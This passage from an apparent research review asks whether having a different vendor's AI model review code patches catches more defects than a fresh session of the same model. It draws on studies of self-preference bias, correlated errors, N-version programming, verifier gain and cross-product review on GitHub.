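Self-preference is a model's tendency to judge its own output more favourably than other judges do. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examined it in text summaries. Without special training, GPT-4 correctly identified its own summary in a pair 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own summaries better, the models' preference for those summaries also grew, which suggested that models favour their own work because they recognise it. Wataoka and colleagues offered a simpler explanation the same year. They proposed that models favour text they find predictable, which includes their own.

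Later work found that much of the measured effect had little to do with authorship. A model that answers a question wrongly may also be bad at judging answers to that question, and might vote for a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35.3% chance of being the better one, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. When the researchers repeated the experiments of four earlier studies in this way, only about half of the results were still statistically significant.

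Hiding authorship reduces the remaining self-preference but doesn't eliminate it. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that changing an answer's superficial features, such as its choice of words, reduced self-preference. When the researchers also neutralised the remaining differences in style, self-preference returned, because the judge could still recognise its own answer by the opinion it expressed. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models compare unaltered answers on one quality at a time instead of giving an overall verdict, which reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. They tested this on general questions, such as how to clean a showerhead, and not on code.

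For code, the most direct evidence comes from *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026). The researchers had models solve 257 small Python problems and then choose the better of two solutions without knowing which model wrote each one. If a model picks its own solution more often than other judges pick it from the same pairs, that suggests self-preference. They found one clear case, when Claude Haiku 4.5 compared its own solutions with DeepSeek-V3's.

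They then normalised the code. A program removed comments, documentation and type annotations (notes on what kind of data a function takes), replaced the names of local variables with `v0`, `v1` and so on, and standardised the layout. The normalised solutions passed exactly the same tests as before. The judges picked Claude Haiku's solution this often:

| Judge | Original code | Normalised code |
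|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.2% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.4% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.2% | 43.5% |

Claude Haiku chose its own solution 11.8 percentage points more often than Gemini did on the original code, but slightly less often on the normalised code. Much of the original gap came from Claude Haiku's tendency to choose documented code. When only one of the two solutions had a documentation comment, Claude Haiku picked that one 84% of the time, and 76% of the time when both solutions were written by other models.

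The models were also poor at recognising their own code. When Barkhordar and Thapa showed them one solution at a time and asked whether they had written it, they scored between 49% and 58% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5 never said yes. When the models had to pick their own solution from a pair, most tended to choose the longer one. They didn't use the evidence of authorship that the code contained, since a simple classifier trained for the purpose could still identify GPT-5's normalised solutions 93% to 96% of the time.

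The functions were short, averaging 7 to 20 lines, and most of the judges were small or fast models. The task also differs from review, because Ana's reviewer sees a single patch and has to look for faults in it. Self-preference could take a different form there, such as reporting fewer problems, but there is no strong evidence so far that a model in a fresh session reviews a patch more leniently because it wrote it. Stripping the comments from a patch before review would also remove explanations that the reviewer might need, which seems like too much to lose to fix a bias that may be small.

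### Gaps that come from training

A model can learn mistakes from its training data. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Model See, Model Do?* using 16,899 one-statement bugs from open-source Java projects, each paired with its fix. They checked which versions appeared in Stack v2, a large public collection of code used to train the models they tested. They then gave each model the code before the faulty line and let it write what came next.

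The models wrote the buggy line far more often than the corrected one, especially if the bug had been in their training data. Having the fix in the training data helped only slightly. These models were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to Opus 5.5, but they show how a model could repeat the same mistake in every session.

Song warns that another developer's model may not have been trained on different data, and two models trained on the same public code can learn the same bugs from it. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that different models tend to produce different types of bugs on the same task, as do different sizes of the same model. But it also found that the bugs often resemble common human errors, because humans wrote much of the training data.

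### The chance that both reviewers miss a defect

The value of a second reviewer depends on how often it misses the same defects as the first. Let *a* be the share of defects that one reviewer misses, *b* the share that the other misses, and *r* the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss a given defect is:

```
P(both miss) = ab + r√(a(1−a)b(1−b))
```

This follows from scoring each reviewer 1 for a defect it misses and 0 for one it finds. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the probability that both miss. That average equals the product of the two average scores, *ab*, plus the covariance of the scores, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The covariance equals *r* times the two standard deviations, √(a(1−a)) and √(b(1−b)).

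If each reviewer misses 40% of defects, *ab* is 0.16 and the square root is 0.24. The result then depends only on *r*:

| Correlation *r* | Calculation | Both miss | At least one finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 + 0 × 0.24 | 16.0% | 84.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.24 | 23.2% | 76.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.24 | 35.2% | 64.8% |

If two reviewers each find 60% of the defects, adding the second raises the share found by 24 percentage points when their misses are independent, by 16.8 points when the correlation between their misses is 0.3, and by only 4.8 points when it is 0.8.

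A weaker second reviewer can leave fewer defects unfound than a stronger one if its misses are less correlated with the first reviewer's. Suppose Ana can choose between a second reviewer that misses 40% of defects with a correlation of 0.8 and one that misses 70% with a correlation of 0.3. The weaker reviewer would leave 34.7% of the defects unfound, slightly fewer than the stronger one's 35.2%. However, the formula ignores false alarms, and a weak reviewer may produce more of them.

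Misses can be correlated even when neither reviewer influences the other. Suppose half of the defects are easy and half are hard, and each session with Opus 5.5 misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, or 40% overall. Two separate sessions both miss 1% of the easy defects (0.1 × 0.1) and 49% of the hard ones (0.7 × 0.7), or 25% overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4). The correlation between their misses is 0.375, all of it because some defects are harder than others.

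Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved that this is unavoidable when someone applies the same method twice and it finds some faults less reliably than others. With two different methods, the outcome depends on whether the same faults are hard for both. In Ana's case, a model from another vendor that struggled with the same hard defects would leave 25% unfound, which is no better than another session with Opus 5.5. If it instead missed 10% of the defects that are hard for Opus and 70% of the easy ones, the two together would miss only 7%, which is less than they would miss if their errors were independent.

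Cross-vendor review therefore works best if the second model has different blind spots, and choosing a model from another company doesn't guarantee that. Littlewood and colleagues had in mind methods as different as testing a program and analysing its code without running it. By their reasoning, a good set of tests might complement Opus 5.5 better than another language model would.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

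Engineers relied on independent mistakes long before LLMs. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them would rarely be wrong at the same time, so the system should be very reliable. The wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310 and Swedish railway signalling both used pairs of separately written programs.

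Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. It described part of an imaginary anti-missile system, a program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it.

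The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. According to the researchers' statistical model, this would have happened on about 126 inputs if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs.

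About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one possible arrangement of the points. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities.

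Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately go wrong in the same places. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. The same caution applies to a second AI reviewer, because models from different vendors can make the same mistakes, just as programmers from different universities can.

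### Do different models fail together?

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used five agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

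Using a different agent helped only a little. Of the 52 pairs of faulty programs written with the same agent, 34 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of the 158 pairs (55%) written with different agents, which mostly ran models from different vendors. The most common fault was a geometry mistake. The specification asked whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

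The average number of failures per million inputs still fell from 387 to 131 when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took each group's majority answer. However, a single program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the original average, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that program.

In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems and calculated how much a majority vote among three programs improved reliability. Three programs by the same model achieved 27% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, while groups that mixed models achieved 44%. All 12 models did better when combined with other models than with more copies of themselves.

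The prompt mattered much less than the model. Groups of programs written under the same prompting style achieved 41% of the possible improvement, and groups that mixed styles achieved 44%, even though one of the styles asked for unconventional solutions. So telling Opus 5.5 to think differently may be a poor substitute for using a different model. The choice of the other model also matters. The failures of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash overlapped much less than those of some pairs of weaker models, even though those pairs also came from different vendors. No combination did better than GPT-OSS alone, which was the strongest of the 12 models.

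A weak model that would make a vote less accurate could still be a useful second reviewer, though. Two wrong programs outvote a right one in a vote among three, but a single correct finding can be enough in a review if somebody checks it and fixes the defect.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied many more models, but not on code. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models both got a question wrong on the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On the second, which had more choices per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

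Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a company raised the agreement rate by 2.2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5 points. If this holds for review, pairing two leading models from different vendors might add less variety than people expect.

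Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models had more distinctive failures. But the two results aren't directly comparable. Kim and colleagues looked at questions that both models had got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer, whereas Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs failed the same tests more often than their individual failure rates would predict, which is closer to *r* in the formula. The tasks Nogueira and colleagues used are also closer to Ana's, but they didn't test the largest models, so it's still unclear whether today's best models share more or fewer of their coding errors.

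Kim and colleagues also found that a model can seem biased towards related models without recognising them. They used one model as a judge, with its own answers as the key for grading other models. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated less accurate models, particularly those from its own company. Hiding the author's name would not prevent this. In Ana's case, if both the writer and the reviewer assume that only line feeds matter, the reviewer will approve the patch no matter whose name is on it.

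### From writing code to reviewing it

Nearly all the evidence on training gaps in code comes from models writing programs, and a model may not have the same gaps when it reviews them. Al-Kaswan and colleagues also measured the probability that each model assigned to each piece of the buggy line and of the corrected line. On two of the measures based on these probabilities, the models consistently favoured the corrected line, although they usually produced the bug when they wrote freely. So Opus 5.5 could write the defect in Ana's patch and still detect it when asked to look for faults in a fresh session. Conversely, a model from another vendor might handle carriage returns correctly in its own code but miss that Ana's patch doesn't.

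Of the three explanations, leniency in the original conversation has the best support for code. Khullar and colleagues varied the conversation while keeping the patch the same, checked the patches with tests, and found an easy remedy that works. The case for self-preference in a fresh session is weak, because Barkhordar and Thapa found only one clear example, and it disappeared when they removed the comments and variable names.

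There is good evidence that different models share many of their coding errors, though fewer than copies of one model do. It is still a conjecture that another vendor's model would therefore find defects in review that a fresh session of the original model would miss.

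## What do controlled tests of a second model show?

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song tests that conjecture in a setting close to the choice Ana faces, comparing a fresh session of the model that wrote the material with models from other vendors.

### Song's experiment

Song used 30 pieces of work: ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them all and then, in separate sessions, inserted five errors into each (150 in total), such as a wrong fact, an internal contradiction or a missing function.

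The test used ten kinds of review. Opus 4.6 reviewed its own work in the original conversation, in a second pass in that conversation, in a fresh session with the original request, and in a fresh session without it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed Opus's work with and without the request. Each kind of review was run three times on each piece of work, for a total of 900 sessions.

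Song excluded 44 sessions from the analysis. The call to the model had failed in 14 of them. The other 30 were one run of same-conversation reviews. Most of the findings in those reviews also appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so Song could not confirm that a model had produced them.

The main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

```
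F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

In the earlier example with ten defects, Opus 5.5 had a precision of 75% and a recall of 60%, so its F1 would be 67%. The other vendor's model had the same recall but a precision of 50%, which gives 55%. A reviewer cannot get a high F1 by reporting everything, because its precision would be too low, or by reporting only the one defect it is sure of, because its recall would be. Song calculated F1 for each session and then averaged the results:

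| Reviewer | All material | Code | Tutorials | Presentation scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, fresh session without the request | 28.6% | 40.7% | 24.5% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.4 without the request | 32.1% | 29.8% | 40.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with the request | 32.3% | 37.2% | 42.1% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro without the request | 29.0% | 23.4% | 38.1% | 25.6% |

GPT-5.4's small overall lead over the fresh Opus session is not statistically significant. Only Opus's second pass in the original conversation, which scored 21.7%, differed significantly from the fresh session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and lighter model, gave no advantage. It scored 24.0% with the request and 27.0% without it, while Opus scored 27.1% even in the original conversation.

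On code, the fresh Opus session had the highest F1. GPT-5.4 had the advantage of seeing the request, which the Opus reviewer hadn't seen, and its recall was slightly higher (40.0% against 36.7%), but its precision was much lower (35.6% against 46.9%). When both saw only the code, GPT-5.4 was 11 points behind. Song did not test the differences on code for significance, and they come from only ten pieces. Still, they give Ana no reason to expect an outside model to do better than a fresh session if she can run only one review.

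The precision figures are probably too low for every reviewer. Song counted a finding as a false alarm if it didn't match one of the inserted errors, even if it was a real defect that Opus had left in the code by accident.

Song attributed 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms to gaps or biases in the reviewer's own knowledge. In 136 of those, the reviewer objected that a feature or tool specific to the writing model did not exist. The sorting relied on a keyword search that nobody checked, so the count is approximate. These objections could plausibly arise when a reviewer's training data is older than the software it is reviewing.

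### How much the reviews overlapped

Opus and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. In the first run, the fresh Opus session matched 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4, given the same prompt, matched 64. Both matched 35 of the same errors, so together they matched 85 (56.7%). Two fresh Opus sessions together matched 64 (42.7%). A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons).

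The two models tended to find the same errors, though. Opus matched 56 errors, or 37.3% of the total. If its findings had been unrelated to GPT-5.4's, it would have matched about 37.3% of the 64 errors that GPT-5.4 matched, which is 24, and the pair would have matched 56 + 64 − 24 = 96 errors. Together they actually matched 85. With these numbers, the formula for the chance that both reviewers miss a defect gives a correlation of 0.31.

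Song also measured, across all the runs, what share of the errors found by either of two reviewers were found by both. This overlap averaged 52% for two fresh Opus sessions, 59% for two GPT-5.4 sessions and 46% for one of each, so using different models reduced it only slightly. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total number of errors found only from 85 to 87.

### Was it the difference or the strength?

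GPT-5.4 also found far more errors than the second Opus session. It matched 64, while the three fresh Opus runs matched 56, 37 and 29. The best pair of Opus runs combined the one that matched 56 with one of the two weaker runs, which added only eight new errors. A second run that matches 37 errors or fewer can't add as many as one that matches 64, whichever company made the model.

By a rough calculation, a stronger second Opus session could account for 15 to 19 of the 21 errors that the mixed pair gained, with no change of vendor. The calculation assumes that this session matched 64 errors, as GPT-5.4 did, and that its misses correlated with the first session's as strongly as those of the actual Opus pair did (0.36 or 0.49, depending on which of the weaker runs was in the pair). The two Opus sessions would then have matched between 79 and 83 errors together, leaving only two to six for the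 difference between the models. The correlation might not stay the same for a stronger session, so these numbers are only a guide.

Song's own data support the same conclusion. On the 29 pieces without a failed session, two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76 of 145 errors, and one GPT-5.4 review plus one Opus review matched 82. The gain of 4.1 percentage points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.1 to +10.3). Someone who had already chosen GPT-5.4 as a reviewer might have done nearly as well by running it twice as by adding Opus.

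The results also varied a lot from run to run. Depending on which runs Song combined, the mixed pairs matched between 67 and 85 errors, and the Opus pairs between 45 and 64. Even the worst mixed pair matched slightly more errors than the best Opus pair, but the headline comparison of 85 with 64 uses the best pair of each kind.

The same confusion can make cross-vendor review look bad. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) took correct solutions to 100 short Python problems and used a program to insert a fault into a copy of each. Two groups of three models then voted on whether each version was faulty. One group consisted of Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The other combined Haiku 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Both groups detected 98% of the faulty programs by majority vote, but the Anthropic group wrongly flagged 27% of the correct ones and the mixed group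 47%.

The mixed group had two older, weaker models in place of Sonnet and Opus, and Haiku on its own flagged 51% of the correct programs, so the result doesn't show that reviewers should all come from one vendor. Kadaboina warns that this was not a controlled comparison. Some of the flagged programs also had real bugs that their tests had missed.

### Other limits of Song's experiment

Opus 4.6 wrote all the material, so the experiment can't show whether Claude would be as useful a partner for GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own work. Opus also inserted the errors deliberately. A model that can insert an error on request can probably recognize it, whereas the case for cross-vendor review concerns mistakes that a model makes without noticing. If Ana's model hasn't learned that a file name can contain a carriage return, it would never plant that bug.

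The program that matched findings to errors used fairly loose criteria. It counted a match whenever a finding gave the same line number as an inserted error, even if the finding described a different problem. Song did not check the matches by hand.

All the material was in Korean, and the program also looked for words from the Korean descriptions of the errors. But 20 of the 30 fresh Opus reviews in the first run were in English, while most of the other reviews were in Korean. The program may therefore have missed some of Opus's correct findings, which would make GPT-5.4 look better by comparison.

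The records also have gaps. Song has no raw output for any of the Opus reviews and calls those records unverified. GPT-5.4 ran inside an agent that could open files in its working directory, and Song doesn't know which directory that was. None of GPT-5.4's findings mention the answer files, but it may still have had access to them.

Song also checked the main result on ReaLMistake, an older public collection of 900 model answers, 649 of them wrong. A mixed pair of reviewers found only 0.5 percentage points more of the wrong answers than two reviews by the model that wrote them, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to +2.2. The models dated from early 2024 and only had to say whether each answer contained an error, so this check neither confirms nor refutes the result for code review.

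### Bugs from real projects

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used bugs that people had found in real software. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects. In half of them, a human reviewer caught the bug before the pull request was merged. In the other half, somebody reported the bug later, and the researchers traced it to the pull request that introduced it.

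The reviewing agent received the project as it stood at the time, without being told that there was a bug, and listed its findings, most serious first. Three models then judged whether any of the first five findings described the known bug. On a sample of 40, their judgments agreed almost perfectly with the researchers'.

Yang and colleagues compared several ways to spend more on a review by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, an orchestrating agent collected three separate reviews by Sol and merged them into a single list. In another, the three reviews came from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Sol. The table shows how often the known bug was among the top five findings, with the average cost of a review in brackets:

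| Review | Bugs caught before merging | Bugs found after merging |
|---|---|---|
| One by Sol | 65.6% ($1.50) | 49.0% ($2.03) |
| Three by Sol | 68.0% ($5.14) | 53.6% ($7.48) |
| One each by Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Sol | 66.8% ($5.57) | 52.8% ($6.91) |
| Five by Sol | 70.4% ($8.07) | 53.6% ($11.47) |
| One by Sol, with a prompt asking for more findings | 71.3% ($1.36) | 54.0% ($1.81) |
| One by Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% ($2.55) | 64.2% ($3.38) |

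Three reviews by one model did about as well as three by different models. The mixed group scored roughly one percentage point lower, which is too small a gap to show that mixing models did harm, and it was slightly better at ranking the bug first. Changing Sol's prompt improved its results more than adding two reviewers did, at about a quarter of the price. A single review by the strongest model did better than every combination.

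This is a better test than Song's of whether using different models matters, because the three models were about equally strong. Alone, Opus 4.8 found 70.0% of the bugs caught before merging and 46.6% of those found afterwards. GPT-5.5 alone found 63.3% and 47.8%, respectively. On the bugs caught before merging, Opus 4.8 did better alone than the group it belonged to.

That last result suggests that the orchestrating agent dropped some good findings when it merged the reviews. The mixed group's final lists were also shorter, averaging 2.9 findings, compared with 3.3 for three reviews by Sol on the same tasks. The agent may have dropped findings that only one model had reported, which are the ones a second vendor is supposed to contribute. A maintainer who read all three reviews might have found more bugs, but would have had more to read.

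CRBugBench was built so that human reviewers had caught half of its bugs. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of that half and 64.2% of the half that humans had missed, so together they caught 82.1% of all the bugs. The correlation between their misses works out to about 0.17, lower than the 0.31 for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in Song's experiment. The two correlations aren't strictly comparable, because the bugs were different and CRBugBench can't include any that nobody ever found. But it would make sense if a person differed more from Claude than GPT does. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites similar evidence from research on test generation, where the errors of model-written checks clustered tightly and human errors varied much more.

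### When the second model replaces the first

In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on patches written by the AI model Qwen3-Coder. For each of 360 reported issues in Python projects, they chose one patch that passed the project's tests and one that failed. Four models estimated the probability that each patch would fail, and a fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave its own estimate. The researchers used 160 of the issues to fit a formula that combined each of the four models' estimates with Gemini's, then tested the formula on the other 200.

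They scored the estimates by their average squared error, so lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

| First reviewer | First reviewer alone | Gemini 3.5 Flash alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.2496 | 0.2325 | 0.2334 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.2486 | 0.2325 | 0.2336 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.2420 | 0.2325 | 0.2328 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2216 | 0.2325 | 0.2199 |

Adding Gemini improved the scores of all four reviewers. But for DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok, Gemini alone scored slightly higher than the combination, so a team could have saved money by using only Gemini. Only the combination of GPT-5.5 and Gemini scored higher than either model alone, and that improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

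Kudum and colleagues also measured how often a reviewer gave the working patch of each pair the lower probability of failure. GPT-5.5 did so 73.5% of the time. Of the many ways they tried to combine the models, the one that had looked best on the first set of issues also scored 73.5%. Accuracy rose to 76.0% when they instead had GPT-5.5 directly compare any two patches it had scored equally, which was necessary for only 9% of the issues.

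None of the reviewers was a Qwen model, so the experiment can't show whether Qwen would have been worse than the others at judging its own patches. The reviewers also couldn't run code.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* summarises an experiment by Pappu and colleagues in which teams of different models performed up to 37.6% worse than their best member, even when told which member was the expert. But *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) estimated that a group could in theory solve up to 83% more problems than its best model. Reaching that ceiling would require picking out a correct program every time one of the models wrote one.

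The two results are compatible, because a group's answers can include the right one and the group can still choose a wrong one. Code review avoids that problem only if someone has time to check each finding.

The recall figures in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) are no use for deciding whether to pair models, because they contradict the paper's description of how it combined reviews. The paper compares five models from four vendors on 150 samples and reports that recall fell from 29.3% for Haiku 4.5 alone to between 19.5% and 22.6% with another model's findings added. But it also says that the combined review kept every finding that either model had made. Adding findings can lower precision but not recall, so there must be a mistake in the calculation or the description.

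Four of the five models Kumar and colleagues tested found none of the performance bugs, such as a database query that runs once for every row of a table. They point out that finding such a bug requires knowing how much data the program will handle, which the changed lines don't show. Adding a reviewer model from another vendor won't help if both models lack that information.

They also found that Haiku 4.5 had higher recall than the larger and more expensive Sonnet 4.6 (29.3% against 24.8%), but lower precision. Haiku also had a higher F1 score in a separate public benchmark. So the better reviewer may be a cheaper model from the same vendor. One of the three authors works at VibeOps, which sells AI code review and whose prompt all five models used.

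### Verifier gain

The best evidence that a model is too easy on mistakes like its own comes from outside code review. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied pairs of models in which one, the solver, answers a question and the other, the verifier, accepts or rejects the answer. If the verifier rejects it, the solver tries again until an answer is accepted. Verifier gain is the improvement that this would bring with unlimited attempts:

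```
gain = share of accepted answers that are correct
       − share of all the solver's answers that are correct
```

Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 questions right. A verifier accepts 54 of the 60 right answers and 16 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 70 accepted answers, 54 are right, or 77%, a gain of 17 percentage points over the solver's 60%. If another verifier accepts the same 54 right answers but 28 of the wrong ones, only 54 of 82 accepted answers are right, or 66%, and the gain drops to six points. The second verifier recognises right answers just as well, but it's much less useful because it accepts more wrong ones.

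Lu and colleagues tested 37 openly available models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of questions. These included logic puzzles, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, school and competition mathematics, common sense, and science. Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking those of a related model, and most from checking those of a model from another family.

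To find out why, Lu and colleagues measured how similar two models' answers were. Among 108 pairs from different families, a verifier whose own answers resembled the solver's was more likely to accept the solver's wrong answers, so its gain was lower. Probably, as Kim and colleagues found with model judges, a verifier doesn't detect a mistake it would have made itself. With another measure of similarity, greater similarity again went with a lower gain for pairs from different families, but with a very slightly higher gain for pairs within a family.

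Some models had also done much of the checking while writing their answers. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained almost nothing from checking their own answers a second time. Likewise, if a coding agent tests its patch before it finishes, a fresh session of the same model may find few further errors.

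Here too, the effect of using a different model is mixed up with the effect of model strength. Checking can add at most 10 percentage points for a solver that is right 90% of the time, but up to 60 for one that is right 40% of the time. A strong model therefore has little room for improvement when it checks its own answers. Many of the answers it checks from other families come from weaker models, so the possible gain is larger even if it checks both equally well. The results on similarity are more convincing than the averages because they include how often the verifier accepts wrong answers, and the solver's accuracy doesn't cap that rate in the same way.

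Lu and colleagues also count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as two families, although both come from the same vendor, Alibaba. The DeepSeek models in the study were versions of Qwen further trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Three of the four main families were therefore built on Qwen, so much of their cross-family checking would be same-vendor review, or close to it, in Ana's case.

None of the nine tasks is code review. The verifier gives one verdict on a short answer, and the solver can discard the answer and start again. This is more like an automatic gate that accepts or rejects whole patches than a reviewer who lists several defects for Ana to fix. The gain was largest for tasks where checking is easier than solving, such as Sudoku, and smaller for questions that depend on factual knowledge. Code review has features of both kinds of task. Ana's reviewer could easily test the patch on a file with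 a carriage return in its name, but choosing that test requires the factual knowledge that such names exist.

### A vendor's own measurement

GitHub has tested cross-vendor review on finished patches using Rubber Duck, a feature of its command-line version of Copilot that asks a model from another family to criticise the agent's plans and work. GitHub reports that Claude Sonnet with Rubber Duck closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Sonnet and the stronger Opus. According to *GitHub Copilot CLI Gets a Second Opinion*, a DevOps.com article, the models were Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the reviewer was GPT-5.4, and the test was SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult problems from open-source projects.

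If Sonnet had solved 40% of the problems and Opus 50%, for example, Sonnet with its reviewer would have solved about 47.5%. This measure is more practical than recall because it counts problems solved rather than comments made. A reviewer that finds real defects but confuses the agent with false alarms would score poorly.

However, the 74.7% doesn't show that the reviewer had to come from another vendor. GPT-5.4 may just have been stronger than Sonnet 4.6, in which case Opus 4.6 might have been as good a reviewer. A fair comparison would also need fresh Sonnet sessions to review Sonnet's plans and work, since any second look might have helped.

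In May, GitHub (2026) extended the feature so that Claude could review work by GPT models, and changed the reviewer for Claude sessions to the newer GPT-5.5. If an experiment showed that GPT's work improved as much with a Claude reviewer as Claude's did with a GPT reviewer, the benefit would be harder to attribute to one vendor having the stronger model.

### What each study varied

A direct test of cross-vendor review would take mistakes that a model had made by accident in real patches. It would then compare a fresh session of that model with an equally strong model from another vendor, giving both the same prompt and the same number of attempts. Each of these studies lacks at least one part of that design:

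| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | Where the defects came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song | The reviewer's model, and with it its strength and the program running it | The material; the prompt and number of reviews in the main comparison | Opus 4.6 inserted them on request |
| Yang and colleagues (CRBugBench) | Whether three reviews came from one model or from three | The pull requests, the number of reviews and the way of merging them | The histories of real projects |
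| Kudum and colleagues | The first reviewer, and whether Gemini's estimate was added | The patches and the code shown to the reviewers | Qwen3-Coder's own failed patches, with no Qwen reviewer |
| Kumar and colleagues | The reviewer's model, and whether another model's findings were added | The samples and the prompt | A program inserted 100; the rest came from real bug fixes |
| Kadaboina | The vendors and the strength of three voting models | The problems and the voting rule | A program altered correct solutions |
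| Lu and colleagues | The solver and the verifier, including their family, size and similarity | The questions and the instructions | The solvers' own wrong answers, none from code review |
| GitHub | Whether GPT-5.4 reviewed Sonnet's plans and work | The coding problems | Sonnet's own mistakes |

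## What happens when AI products review each other's patches in practice?

AI products have reviewed tens of thousands of each other's patches on GitHub, though they review their own far more often. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb searched public GitHub activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 and identified 2,830,284 pull requests by AI agents. AI products reviewed 248,641 of these (8.8%). The product that wrote the patch reviewed 208,145, and a different product reviewed 45,269 (1.6% of all the pull requests). Both counts include the 4,773 that had both kinds of review.

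Nearly all cross-product reviews are recent. One study found 57 pull requests with such a review in the first quarter of 2025 and 25,492 in the third.

### Identifying the author and the reviewer

An account name often doesn't reveal which AI wrote a pull request, because some agents work through the user's own account. The researchers therefore looked for two kinds of signature: text that an agent leaves in the pull request, such as Claude Code's co-author line or a link to Cursor's website, and accounts that only the vendor controls, such as `coderabbitai[bot]`.

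They didn't accept a branch name such as `codex/fix-restore` as evidence on its own, because users can choose any name. Mainly for this reason, they excluded 38% of the 4.56 million pull requests that a looser first search found.

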